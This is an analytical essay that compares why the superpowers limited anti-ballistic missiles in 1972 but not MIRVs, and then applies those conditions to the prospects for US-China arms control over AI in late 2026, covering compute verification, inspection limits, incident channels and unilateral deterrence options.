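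The Soviet motive was probably more competitive than the preamble suggests. In December 1970 Moscow proposed reaching an agreement on ABMs first and leaving offensive weapons for later. University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* notes that this would have let the Soviets keep modernising their missiles. They planned far fewer interceptors than the Americans and had good reason to fear American electronics. Nixon eventually accepted a separate ABM treaty, and in return the Soviets accepted a five-year freeze on the number of missile launchers.

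For the most senior American officials, lack of money mattered most. Nixon was still asking Congress for more Safeguard sites in 1971, and he would probably have built them if the Senate had been enthusiastic, whatever Kissinger later said about stability. But the stability argument was one reason the Senate was so divided. It also gave the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Smith headed, a worked-out alternative to offer once Safeguard was in trouble.

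*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) concludes that the treaty served disarmament, stability and national advantage at once. That seems right, and it helps explain why the treaty passed so easily. A senator could vote for it to save money, to calm a future crisis or to hold back the Soviets, without deciding which reason was best.

### Why the same talks left MIRVs alone

MIRVs worsen the situation in the earlier example, even without a shield. Suppose each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. The table shows what happens when one side attacks all 1,000 of the other's silos.

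| | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads aimed at each silo | 1 | 2 |
| Missiles the attacker uses | 1,000 | 667 |
| Missiles the attacker keeps | 0 | 333 |
| Victim's missiles that survive | 200 | 40 |
| Warheads left to retaliate | 200 | 120 |

If each missile carries a single warhead, the attacker uses up its whole force and the victim still has 200 missiles. An attacker whose missiles carry several warheads each (MIRVs) destroys 96 per cent of the victim's missiles and keeps a third of its own. A shield of 100 interceptors would then let through only 20 of the victim's 120 retaliating warheads. Missile submarines would still deter the attack, but each side would be more tempted to strike the other's silos.

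American officials defended MIRVs mainly as a way to get through Soviet missile defences. An ABM ban could remove that need, but MIRVs were also meant from the start to hit more targets. Krepon, in *Why MIRV?*, quotes Ronald Tammen's finding that planners devised them for Minuteman in 1962–63 as an economical way to do so. McNamara gave both reasons when he described MIRVs to *Life* magazine in 1967.

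The United States first flight-tested MIRVs on 16 August 1968. In 1969 Smith proposed that both superpowers "stop where we are", with no more ABMs, no MIRVs and no additional missile launchers. He warned Nixon that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon forbade him to present the plan to the Soviets. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both sides to halt new strategic weapons, but it did not bind the president.

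Later that month the White House did offer a MIRV ban, in a form the Soviets were sure to reject. It would have banned testing and deployment but not production, and it required inspectors on Soviet soil. The United States had nearly finished its tests, so it could have gone on making and storing MIRVs. The Soviets replied with a ban on production and deployment that required no inspectors and allowed testing, which they had not yet begun. Smith wrote in his memoirs that a cynic might suspect the two governments of cooperating to avoid a ban while appearing to want one.

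The American lead in MIRVs made a fair bargain difficult. Spiers, a State Department official who favoured a ban, conceded in March 1970 that the United States could already deploy MIRVs without further tests, and that the Soviets might refuse an agreement that kept them from catching up. Nixon saw the lead as a reason to avoid a ban, because the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in the number of missiles and he hoped better technology would make up for it. In 1973, the administration wanted to keep its own land-based MIRVs and stop the Soviets from testing theirs, a position Kissinger privately called "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

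Verification was also a real problem, especially once testing was complete. Satellites and radars could detect a flight test in which one missile sent warheads to several targets. After a country had finished testing, however, outsiders could not tell whether a missile in its silo carried one warhead or three. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore insisted on inspections. A committee of presidential advisers under the banker John McCloy replied that a ban on flight tests was enough and that American intelligence could monitor it. Pentagon officials objected that the Soviets had already tested a missile with three warheads that could not be aimed separately, and might turn it into a MIRV without another flight test. Even after American testing had ended, Potter (1977) called it a myth that the time for an effective, verifiable ban had passed.

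In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), Krepon attributes American MIRVs mainly to the Soviet build-up and the military's wish to be able to destroy more targets, and calls verification "hardly decisive". The evidence mostly supports him. A government that wanted a ban would have tried to find out whether the Soviets would accept one, but Nixon kept his negotiators from raising the subject in the opening round.

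The military strongly wanted MIRVs because they were cheap and they worked. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the Soviet force of land-based missiles grew from about 1,000 to about 1,500 during the talks, while the American force stayed at 1,054. Congress was unwilling to buy more missiles, but it was already funding more warheads for existing ones. Kissinger wrote in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that the administration had been reluctant to give up the only funded offensive programme that could counter the Soviet build-up.

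MIRVs and ABMs also affected each other's political prospects. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, observed in 1970 that American MIRVs would be easier to defend before Congress if the Soviets kept a few interceptors around Moscow. Kieninger thinks this was why the White House and the Pentagon resisted a total ABM ban, which Semenov seemed willing to discuss in July 1971. If Nitze was right that the prospect of MIRVs persuaded the Soviets that a large shield was futile, the failure to restrain MIRVs also helped make restraint on ABMs possible.

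The Soviets began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974. Their missiles were larger than the American ones and could carry more warheads. Smith's agency had warned of this in 1969 and had calculated that 400 of the heaviest missiles could one day aim 3,200 warheads at the Minuteman silos. Kissinger now saw little benefit in matching the Soviets warhead for warhead, because that "just makes it a first strike world again". At Vladivostok in November 1974, the two governments provisionally agreed to limit each side to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs, which was too high to solve the problem.

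Kissinger later told reporters that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. Krepon thinks this was not candid, since everyone involved knew what would follow. Kissinger had heard the warning in Moscow in 1967. His defenders can reply that nobody knows whether the Soviets would have agreed to a ban. William Hyland, one of his closest aides, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of the talks, but doubted that Nixon could have forced the Pentagon to give up both MIRVs and ABMs and also persuaded the Soviets.

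The ABM Treaty prevented a race in missile defences but did little to slow the race in offensive missiles. The National Security Archive judges that it may have slowed that race slightly. Each superpower eventually had more than 10,000 strategic warheads.

### From Reagan's shield to the end of the treaty

In March 1983 President Reagan called for research on a shield that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) included lasers and other weapons in space, which the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned. Lawyers in Reagan's administration reinterpreted the treaty to allow their development and testing, although several of the Americans who had negotiated it said the new reading was wrong. President Clinton's administration later restored the original reading.

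At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing all their nuclear weapons. Gorbachev wanted SDI research confined to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. Reagan offered to share the finished shield, but Gorbachev did not believe the United States would do so. The summit ended without an agreement because they could not resolve their dispute over SDI. The following year Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition for a treaty banning medium-range missiles, and the United States never built the shield Reagan had described.

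By June 1990 the two governments had adopted the argument that Kosygin had found odd. In a joint statement on strategic stability, Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush said that future agreements should reduce the incentives for a nuclear first strike by reducing the number of warheads on each missile and favouring weapons that could survive an attack. They also agreed to consider offensive and defensive weapons together.

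START II, which Bush signed with the Russian president Boris Yeltsin in January 1993, would have applied this by banning MIRVs on land-based missiles. The previous treaty, START I, let inspectors look under a missile's nose cone and count the warheads, so verification was no longer an obstacle. But the ban would have hurt Russia more than the United States, because Russia kept a much larger share of its warheads on land-based missiles. START II never took effect. The Russian parliament did not approve it until 2000, and then only on conditions tied to preserving the ABM Treaty.

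President George W. Bush wanted defences against countries such as North Korea, and regarded the ABM Treaty as a relic. He gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the United States left six months later, as Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records. Vladimir Putin called this a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the withdrawal, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, so it could keep its land-based MIRVs.

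The immediate arms race that some people had predicted when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty did not happen. In May 2002 Bush and Putin signed another treaty to cut deployed warheads, and both arsenals went on shrinking for years. The United States built only a few dozen interceptors against long-range missiles. Russia reacted slowly, mostly by changing the kinds of weapons it built. In 2018 Putin unveiled several designed to get past missile defences, including the Poseidon torpedo, and blamed the American withdrawal. He had other reasons to want new weapons, but these make little sense without American defences to evade.

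### What the success had and the failure lacked

| Condition | ABMs in 1972 | MIRVs in 1970–72 |
|---|---|---|
| Influential people feared instability | Yes | Yes |
| Neither side had a lead it was determined to keep | Mostly, because neither had a working nationwide shield | No, because the United States was four or five years ahead |
| Each side could see whether the other was cheating | Yes, because nationwide defence needed large radars that took years to build | Only during flight tests |
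| The armed forces could do without the weapon | Yes, because missiles could still get through to deter an attack | No, because the Pentagon wanted more warheads and had no cheaper way to get them |
| The weapon performed poorly for its price | Yes | No |
| Legislators were ready to refuse the money | Very nearly | No, although most senators wanted a mutual halt |
| Limits came before the technology was ready | Yes, for nationwide and space-based systems | No, because American tests were nearly complete |

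Two cases that differ in six ways can't show which difference mattered most, but later events help a little. START II solved the verification problem and still failed, so verification alone is not enough. In 2014 the United States finished reducing its Minuteman missiles to one warhead each, though no treaty required it, because it no longer thought it needed the extra warheads on them. Together with Nixon's behaviour in 1969 and 1970, this suggests that military demand mattered more than verification. Restraint on ABMs also weakened once one side was confident enough to do without it. When the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, it was far richer than Russia and worried more about other enemies.

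Timing was probably the condition governments could have changed most easily. American MIRV testing lasted about two years, from August 1968 to the summer of 1970, and a ban on further tests would have been much easier to negotiate near the beginning. Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American SALT delegation, believed that Johnson would have been willing to propose a complete ban on MIRVs and ABMs. But four days after the first test, Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson put off the talks. Nixon then took most of a year to settle his position, and the negotiators did not meet in Helsinki until 15 months after testing began.

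## Could the same fear produce restraint over AI?

The superpowers agreed to limit anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) when neither had a lead it was determined to keep and each could see whether the other was cheating. They did not limit multiple warheads (MIRVs), because the United States was years ahead and had nearly finished its tests. AI in late 2026 resembles each case in some ways, but limiting it poses two problems that neither case did.

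| Condition | AI in December 2026 | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fear | Both governments worry about accidents and misuse, but less about a first strike | ABMs, though the fear is weaker |
| Rough parity | Public models are months apart, but Washington wants to stay ahead | Between the two |
| Verification | Outsiders can see large computing sites but not what the machines are doing | MIRVs once testing was over |
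| Distinguishability | Military and civilian AI look alike | Neither, because interceptors and warheads had no civilian version |
| Control over the builders | Private companies build the best models | Neither, because governments ordered every missile |

### Fear and parity

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks neither government wants the other to lose control of its AI or terrorists to steal the best models. He suggests each might even want the other's AI to be secure, just as each wants the other's nuclear weapons to be well guarded.

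These are good reasons to cooperate, but a government can act on all of them and still want a decisive lead. The argument behind the ABM Treaty was that the competition itself made war more likely, and neither Xi nor Trump says much about that danger in AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi called on the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). Trump vowed at the same summit to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026). An agreement is still possible under a sceptical president, since Nixon signed the ABM Treaty without being persuaded by the stability argument, although he had a reluctant Senate to deal with.

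China's public models are three to seven months behind the American ones, while the United States was four or five years ahead in MIRVs. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume as Brundage, expect the gap to stay too narrow for either country to reshape the world while it is ahead. But parity helped produce restraint in 1972 because neither side thought it would lose much by stopping. American officials think they would lose something by stopping now, and they designed the chip controls to protect it. Even Amodei's plan for slowing down lets American companies slow only by as much as they lead.

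### The dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. An inspection has to reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the host would be weaker in a war. For many technologies, some level of inspection does both. The range of workable inspections narrows if military and civilian versions look alike, because inspectors need a closer look to tell them apart. It narrows further if the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, because a close look then exposes much else.

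Vaynman and Volpe call proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency "fundamentally flawed" because AI, unlike nuclear plants, is not separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces.

The size of the dead zone depends on what an agreement limits. Vaynman and Volpe's argument is strongest against a ban on military uses, because inspectors would have to know what each model was for. A limit on the size of training runs would not require that. Brundage also thinks researchers could design audits that confirm a rule is being followed and reveal little else. If he is right, the dead zone is smaller than Vaynman and Volpe suggest. But it would still include what matters most in a crisis, which is whether the rival's AI can find and destroy one's weapons.

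Their own solution is to make military AI easier to recognise instead of trying to limit AI. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would agree that military systems must use distinct hardware, carry verifiable watermarks or follow particular safety protocols. Companies would join to win government contracts at a premium, avoid exclusion from rich markets and get state help with the cost of complying. Members could shut out anyone who refused, so the cartel would not need every country to sign a treaty.

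The plan has a serious gap because a watermark can prove that a system is military, but the lack of one can't prove that it is civilian. A government planning a surprise attack would have a strong reason to leave its best targeting software unmarked. The cartel would work better in peacetime, when most military AI is routine and governments mainly want to know which drones and data centres to worry about. It would also need American and Chinese companies to agree on standards while their governments restrict trade between them.

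### What inspectors could check

The most promising thing to inspect is computing power. Training a leading model takes a huge number of specialised chips, and a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands dominate their production. The data centres that house the chips are large and use a great deal of electricity. A country can't build them quickly or hide them well, which was also true of the big radars that made the ABM Treaty easy to monitor.

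| Question | Could a rival find out? |
|---|---|
| How many advanced chips exist | Mostly, while few factories can make them |
| Where the largest computing sites are | Yes, from construction and power use |
| Who is using a site | Partly, because companies rent machines abroad |
| How large a training run is | Perhaps, with records or monitoring built into the chips |
| What a model can do | Only by testing it |
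| Whether a developer has found a better algorithm | Hardly ever |

Brundage describes a form of accounting that would reduce the uncertainty. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, so a country could show how it had used most of its chips and leave only a small amount of computing unaccounted for ("dark compute").

Suppose a treaty forbids any training run that uses as much computing as 100,000 chips can do in three months, and a country owns a million chips. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, the other 50,000 could complete a forbidden run in six months. If inspectors can account for 99 per cent, the remaining 10,000 would take two and a half years. Accounting for more of the chips therefore gives the other side more time to notice and respond, though it can't prevent cheating. A new algorithm that halved the computing needed would halve both times, and inspectors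 would probably not know about it.

China's growing chip industry will make the counting harder. Brundage thinks the counting could still work as long as the most advanced factories remain enormously expensive, wherever they are. Nobody has yet built the whole system, and he points out that earlier arms control agreements took years of research and negotiation.

### Governments don't build the models

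Nixon and Brezhnev could each order their own side to comply with the ABM Treaty, but an American president would have to impose an AI agreement on companies whose value depends on staying ahead. The action-reaction dynamic also operates between these firms. Brundage notes that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had safety policies under which they might relax their safeguards if a competitor did.

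Governments have some power over AI developers. Brundage suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on following agreed rules, and disabling the chips remotely if a violation is confirmed. This might work on firms in the United States and allied countries. China would be foolish to depend on chips that Washington could switch off, so the same measure would give it another reason to make its own.

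One advantage of private ownership, Perry World House points out, is that companies' standards and testing practices are already partly public, so an agreement can refer to them more easily than to a secret weapons programme. But no government can recall a model once a company has published it for anyone to download.

### Is the danger in moving fast or in waiting?

Political scientist Sarah Kreps argues, in her chapter of a volume she wrote with colleagues, that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when each side knows something powerful is coming but can't tell how close the other is. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers were unsure of each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She proposes moving faster and more openly, with published test results and visible measures of computing and energy use. She hopes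 AGI would then help governments forecast how a rival would interpret their moves. She admits that a country that opened up while its rival stayed secret might lose out.

Brundage thinks speed is the danger. Companies under pressure cut corners, and outside testers often got days or weeks with a new model, when they once might have had months. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other so quickly that people can't stop the escalation. The superpowers had years to develop hotlines and ideas about deterrence, whereas the balance in AI might change within weeks.

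Much of this disagreement comes from their forecasts. In September 2025, Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost all valuable computer-based work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. A murky period is a much more serious problem if it lasts 20 years than if it lasts two. Progress since then has looked more like Brundage's forecast, so the world is getting the speed that Kreps wanted, but not the openness, because the leading laboratories keep their strongest models to themselves and both governments are adding controls.

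Kreps's argument holds only if faster development doesn't raise the annual risk of war too much. Suppose the murky period lasts 20 years and carries a 2 per cent risk of war each year. The total chance of war is then 33 per cent. If faster development shortens the period to five years and raises the annual risk to 5 per cent, the total falls to 23 per cent and Kreps is right. If the annual risk rises to 10 per cent instead, the total is 41 per cent and Brundage is right. The break-even point is just under 8 per cent, so cutting the period to a quarter of its length reduces the total risk only if the annual risk rises less than about fourfold.

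Speed makes each year more dangerous, because it leaves less time to check a warning and lets power shift further before the declining state can react. The calculation also assumes that the danger ends when AGI arrives, but Burdette and Demelash thought the first state to have AGI might attack to keep its monopoly.

Openness about AI progress is better than speed for avoiding a pre-emptive strike. A government strikes first when it thinks an attack on it is likely enough, and rumours of a secret breakthrough make an attack seem more likely. Openness helps if the truth is less frightening than the rumour, as it was for Americans who feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. It would not help if it revealed that one side was about to pull far ahead.

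### Making an attack less attractive without a treaty

A government can also act alone to make an attack on its AI programme less tempting. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, sorts the options into three approaches, each changing a different part of the attacker's calculation.

In one version of the earlier example, a government counts life under a dominant rival as a loss of 100 and a war as a loss of 200, and it sees a 60 per cent chance that the rival will become dominant. An attack would halve that chance but carry a 10 per cent risk of war.

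| Approach | What changes | Expected gain from attacking | Expected cost | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| Protect | An attack removes only a quarter of the danger | 15 | 20 | No |
| Threaten | The risk of war rises to 20 per cent | 30 | 40 | No |
| Reassure | Life under the rival would be a loss of only 50 | 15 | 20 | No |

Protection includes hardening, hiding and defending data centres, and keeping spare capacity, perhaps in allied countries. Most of these measures work whatever the rival does, but the owner pays for them in advance, and an attacker can choose whichever weak point remains. Mueller adds that protection deters attackers only if they lose something when an attack fails. A hacker who risks almost nothing may keep trying even when success is unlikely.

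Threats are easier to make for a country that already has strong armed forces, but they work badly against attacks that are too small to justify a war or that nobody can trace. Threatening to retaliate in kind may not be enough to deter a state that is losing the race, because it might gladly lose its own AI programme if that wrecked the leading state's.

Reassurance could mean joint research, open inspection or deliberately leaving one's own AI exposed. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a warning, because its leaders chose a disastrous war when they found peace on the available terms intolerable. He doubts that reassurance alone would satisfy Beijing or Washington soon, since each will judge the other more by its past actions than by its promises. He thinks rewards work best when they are ongoing and stop if the other side misbehaves.

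Approaches to restraint can conflict. A state can't fully protect its data centres and also leave them open to attack to reassure a rival. This conflict is one of the disputes over mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Sharing technology to calm a rival may also make the rival better at attacking.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by RAND in April, builds on the protective approach. Its strategy would have the United States make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, so that the country could avoid disaster whatever course the race took. The strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it down. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before deciding how to respond. A president who can do that has less reason to act on a doubtful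 warning.

Mazarr proposes a broader approach, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind, and prepare society for AI-driven attacks and accidents. That preparation would include stronger cyber security and practice at running essential services when systems fail. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work, but thinks the promises would provide a basis for other measures.

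His plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually. If power could shift within weeks, a promise not to attack would be hardest to keep just when it mattered, and resilience that takes ten years to build might come too late.

Several of these measures could look offensive from the other side:

- **Hardening data centres** can alarm a rival that was counting on being able to sabotage them.
- **Missile defences around AI sites** raise the same suspicion as ABMs did, especially if the radars and interceptors could also protect cities or nuclear forces.
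- **Countering a rival's new weapons** is ambiguous, because one way to counter a missile is to destroy its launcher first.
- **Better intelligence** can calm a government that has been imagining the worst. But a hacker who gets inside a laboratory to watch could also sabotage it, and the victim can't easily tell which is intended.
- **Pre-emptive raids**, which Mueller includes under protection, are attacks however defensive the motive.

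Better ways to trace an attack look much safer. They make it harder for a third country to start a war between the other two, and Mueller sees no drawback to them. Repairing civilian software and training hospitals to work without computers are also hard to mistake for preparations to attack, but in the 1970s some American officials took Soviet civil defence as a sign that Moscow thought it could win a nuclear war.

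### Where diplomacy stands

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was one of principle, with no means of checking compliance. Perry World House observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons by itself, but have not yet formally committed to renouncing one. The statement also leaves open how much a human decision may rest on AI, since a president who orders a launch because a computer has reported an attack is still in control, at least formally.

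In 2025 the two governments mostly set out competing plans. The White House published its Action Plan in July. Three days later in Shanghai, China's premier, Li Qiang, presented a plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation.

The U.S. and China resumed direct talks on AI in September 2026. Officials had met in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, although *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls the September meeting the first AI dialogue between the two countries. On a visit to Washington, Xi told Trump that they could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

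The visit produced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The Chinese text refers to "AI", while the American one refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind. The next exchange was due in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

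If American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese military network, Beijing might take it for the start of an attack. A quick explanation through an incident channel could lower its estimate of the danger. But Washington would have to know what the agents had done, and a government that was attacking would give the same explanation. The channel would be more useful if the two sides agreed beforehand on what evidence could support the explanation, such as records of the agents' instructions. Brundage points out that the nuclear hotline came only after the Cuban missile crisis, so the two governments are at least starting earlier on AI.

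Nuclear diplomacy has gone backwards. New START, which had capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House blames the war in Ukraine and American worries about whether the US arsenal was large enough, given China's build-up. In May, a review conference for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also ended without an agreed document.

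Now that New START's cap has ended, a government that fears an AI-assisted first strike can build more warheads so that more would survive. That could make a disarming strike harder, but it would also encourage its rivals to build more.

Trump, Xi and Putin held their countries' first three-way summit on 19 November. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and that Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply. Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. But Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has little reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States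 and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told the Associated Press that the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks.

Three days before the summit, Washington restricted Chinese firms' access to rented chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists those curbs among the threats to the improved relations. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 in December, according to NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026).

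### Would China cheat, or would a deal freeze it in second place?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants an agreement for two reasons. The first is that American courts would make American companies obey it, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. The second is that China is behind in models and chips, so it gains by slowing everyone else down. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. They also think inspection is hopeless because the same model can write a legal brief and help hackers. Their alternative is for the United States to go as fast as it can and deny China chips, software and talent.

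Cheating is a danger, but how much it matters depends on what a cheat would gain before anyone noticed. The Soviet Union violated the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites found it in 1983, and the Soviets eventually tore it down without having gained a nationwide defence. A secret training run would be harder to find and might be worth far more, so the Krasnoyarsk case is only limited reassurance about AI.

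Dodge and Hochberg say nobody can monitor computing power well enough for a treaty, but their own strategy requires knowing where the chips go, and they describe smuggling and cloud rentals that already defeat export controls. They could answer that imperfect controls still slow China down, whereas a treaty that could be evaded would slow only the side that obeyed it. That is a fair objection to a treaty without inspections, but a weaker one to a treaty that would let the United States resume racing as soon as it detected a serious violation.

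Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du give a narrower reply in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026). They argue that the United States can benefit from cooperation on safety without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down, because both countries want to contain an AI-driven cyber incident before it spreads through shared software and third countries. This seems right, and it avoids most of the cheating problem, since a country that broke such an agreement would mainly hurt itself. But the agreement would do little to reassure a government that fears permanent defeat.

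Zhang and Du add that Beijing worries that slowing down would leave it further behind, the opposite of Washington's worry. Both worries can be reasonable, because they concern different agreements. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and China has 50. If both stop where they are, China stays at half the American level. If both accept a ceiling of 100, China catches up while the United States stands still. The superpowers had a similar problem with MIRVs, when each proposed a ban that suited its own stage of testing.

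A ceiling of 120 for the United States and 90 for China would split the difference, but its appeal to Washington would depend on what Washington expected without a deal. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the American hold on key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years, and they take this as a reason to use the advantage while it lasts. It is also a reason to negotiate early, because the United States will have less to offer or withhold once China can make the chips itself.
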